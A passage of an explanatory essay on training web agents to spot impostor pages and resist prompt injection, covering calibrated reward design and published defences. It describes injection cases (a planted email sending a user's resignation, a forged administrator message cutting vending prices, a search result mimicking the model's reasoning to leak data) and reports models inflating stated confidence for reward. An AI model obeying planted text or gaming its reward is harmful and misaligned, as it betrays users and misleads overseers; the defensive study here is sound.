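Under the simple reward, the model that distrusts everything scores higher than the model that checks, but under R it scores much lower. Trainers would also need to subtract points when a model takes risky actions or claims checks it never made, since neither part of R measures these.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a similar combination for question answering. The model receives a point for a correct answer and a Brier penalty based on its confidence in its answer. *Narrow Decision Models* warns that a model rewarded only for being right is likely to become overconfident.

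Averaging over users gives another reason to use the Brier score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a Brier-like reward by averaging over different risk tolerances, and the same reasoning works for web pages. Suppose each user trusts a page when *p* exceeds a personal threshold *t*, and thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the loss is scaled to *t* for a false clearance and 1 − *t* for a false alarm, which fits the earlier rule that the threshold is C/(C + D).

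If the page is an impostor, it misleads the users whose thresholds are below *p*:

average cost = ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²/2

If the page is authentic, the users whose thresholds are above *p* avoid it needlessly:

average cost = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2

In both cases, the result is half the Brier score. A model with a good Brier score is therefore reasonably useful both to readers and to people about to pay, even though they need different levels of certainty.

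Keeping the probability separate from the verdict also matters. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines rewards for correct answers that vary with the model's stated confidence, and reports that in practice models manipulated their stated confidence to increase their reward.

*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for penalizing some errors more than others during training. The researchers trained a model to judge each click that a web agent proposed, and penalized it ten times as much for approving a deceptive click as for rejecting a legitimate one. Without the unequal penalties, the rate at which the model approved deceptive clicks rose from 9.75% to 27.53%.

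The study's reward doesn't encourage a model to report its true confidence, though. Leaving aside some adjustments, a model that approves a click with confidence *g* gains *g* if it is right and loses 10*g* if the click is deceptive. If its chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is g × (q − 10(1 − q)). It therefore maximises its expected reward by stating the highest possible confidence when *q* is above 10/11, about 91%, and the lowest possible otherwise. The study also concerns deceptive buttons and pop-ups, which appear on authentic pages too.

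### What developers have published

Developers have published much more about prompt injection than about impostor pages. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude on simulated web content that contains planted instructions, and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply. An attacker that tried many known methods succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 8.0% of attempts. The rate fell to 1.4% when Anthropic added its improved safeguards, such as classifiers that scan incoming content, so training was only part of the defence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the newer Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

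OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trains a model to find such attacks and then uses those attacks to retrain its browser agent. In one attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

OpenAI later trained a stronger attacker alongside the models it attacked. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so a model that refused everything would have failed. OpenAI used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, which then gave in to fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts in a held-out test.

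These prompt injection results may not carry over to impostor pages. Following a planted instruction usually means doing something the user didn't request, so the model can resist by sticking to the user's task. On a fake login page, typing the password is part of that task, so a model that resists almost all prompt injections could still log in to the wrong site.

The training method probably carries over. An attacking model could write impostor pages while the defending model learned to recognize them and to complete the same task on authentic ones. *AdvSim2Real* rewards the attacker only when its change turns a successful run into a failure. This rule is useful because the attacker would otherwise earn credit for mistakes the defender would have made anyway.

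### Wrong proportions and stale lists

Training on equal numbers of authentic and impostor pages can make a model too suspicious in use, even if it is well calibrated on those pages. A model trained on that mix should give a page a 50% chance of being authentic when the evidence favours neither answer. If only 2% of the pages people ask about are impostors, the same page should get 98%. Trainers can use a more realistic mix or correct the probabilities afterwards, but either way they would have to estimate the real proportions.

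If trainers use real companies, the model may memorize their domains. A model that had learned only claude.ai as Claude's address would reject claude.com, and if a company let a memorized domain expire, the model might trust whoever registered it next. With invented companies, the model would have to look for evidence. Some episodes could include an incomplete or outdated list of official domains, so that the model learns to treat a domain's absence from the list as a reason to check.

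Developers can also keep such lists outside the model, where they are easier to update. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the user draws up a list of trusted domains and email contacts for the agent. The study doesn't cover attacks on the trusted sources themselves, such as a break-in at a company on the list.

### Simulated pages and imitated notices

A model trained on simulated web pages may learn to recognize signs of the simulation instead of signs of deception. If one program writes every impostor page in the training set, the model could identify those pages by the phrases or layouts that the program often uses. Training on saved real pages would reduce this problem, and so would making the authentic and impostor versions with the same tools.

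Hashmi and colleagues found that some skills learned in simulation transfer outside it. They trained an agent on pages generated by another model, and its success at filling in forms in a real browser rose from 25.6% to 44.4%. But they tested its resistance to attacks only inside the simulation, where its completion rate against an unfamiliar attacker rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. The simulator sometimes softened or omitted implausible attacks, so a real attacker might be harder to resist.

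Training a model to trust a particular source gives attackers a reason to imitate that source. Wallace and colleagues' attacker got an AI agent running a vending machine to cut prices to $0.50 by adding made-up details to a message so that it seemed to come from a trusted administrator. In another attack, the attacker wrote a search result that resembled the defending model's own reasoning and cited a policy that didn't exist. The model continued as if the reasoning were its own and ran a command that sent out simulated private data.

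Official news notices would be an obvious target for forgery, since a model that had learned to believe anything laid out like one could accept a fake in a web page. Developers can have software mark where each piece of text came from and remove fake markings from pages and user messages. They could also include forged notices in training and reward the model for treating them as ordinary text. Training would also need genuine notices of surprising events, or the model might learn to reject those too.
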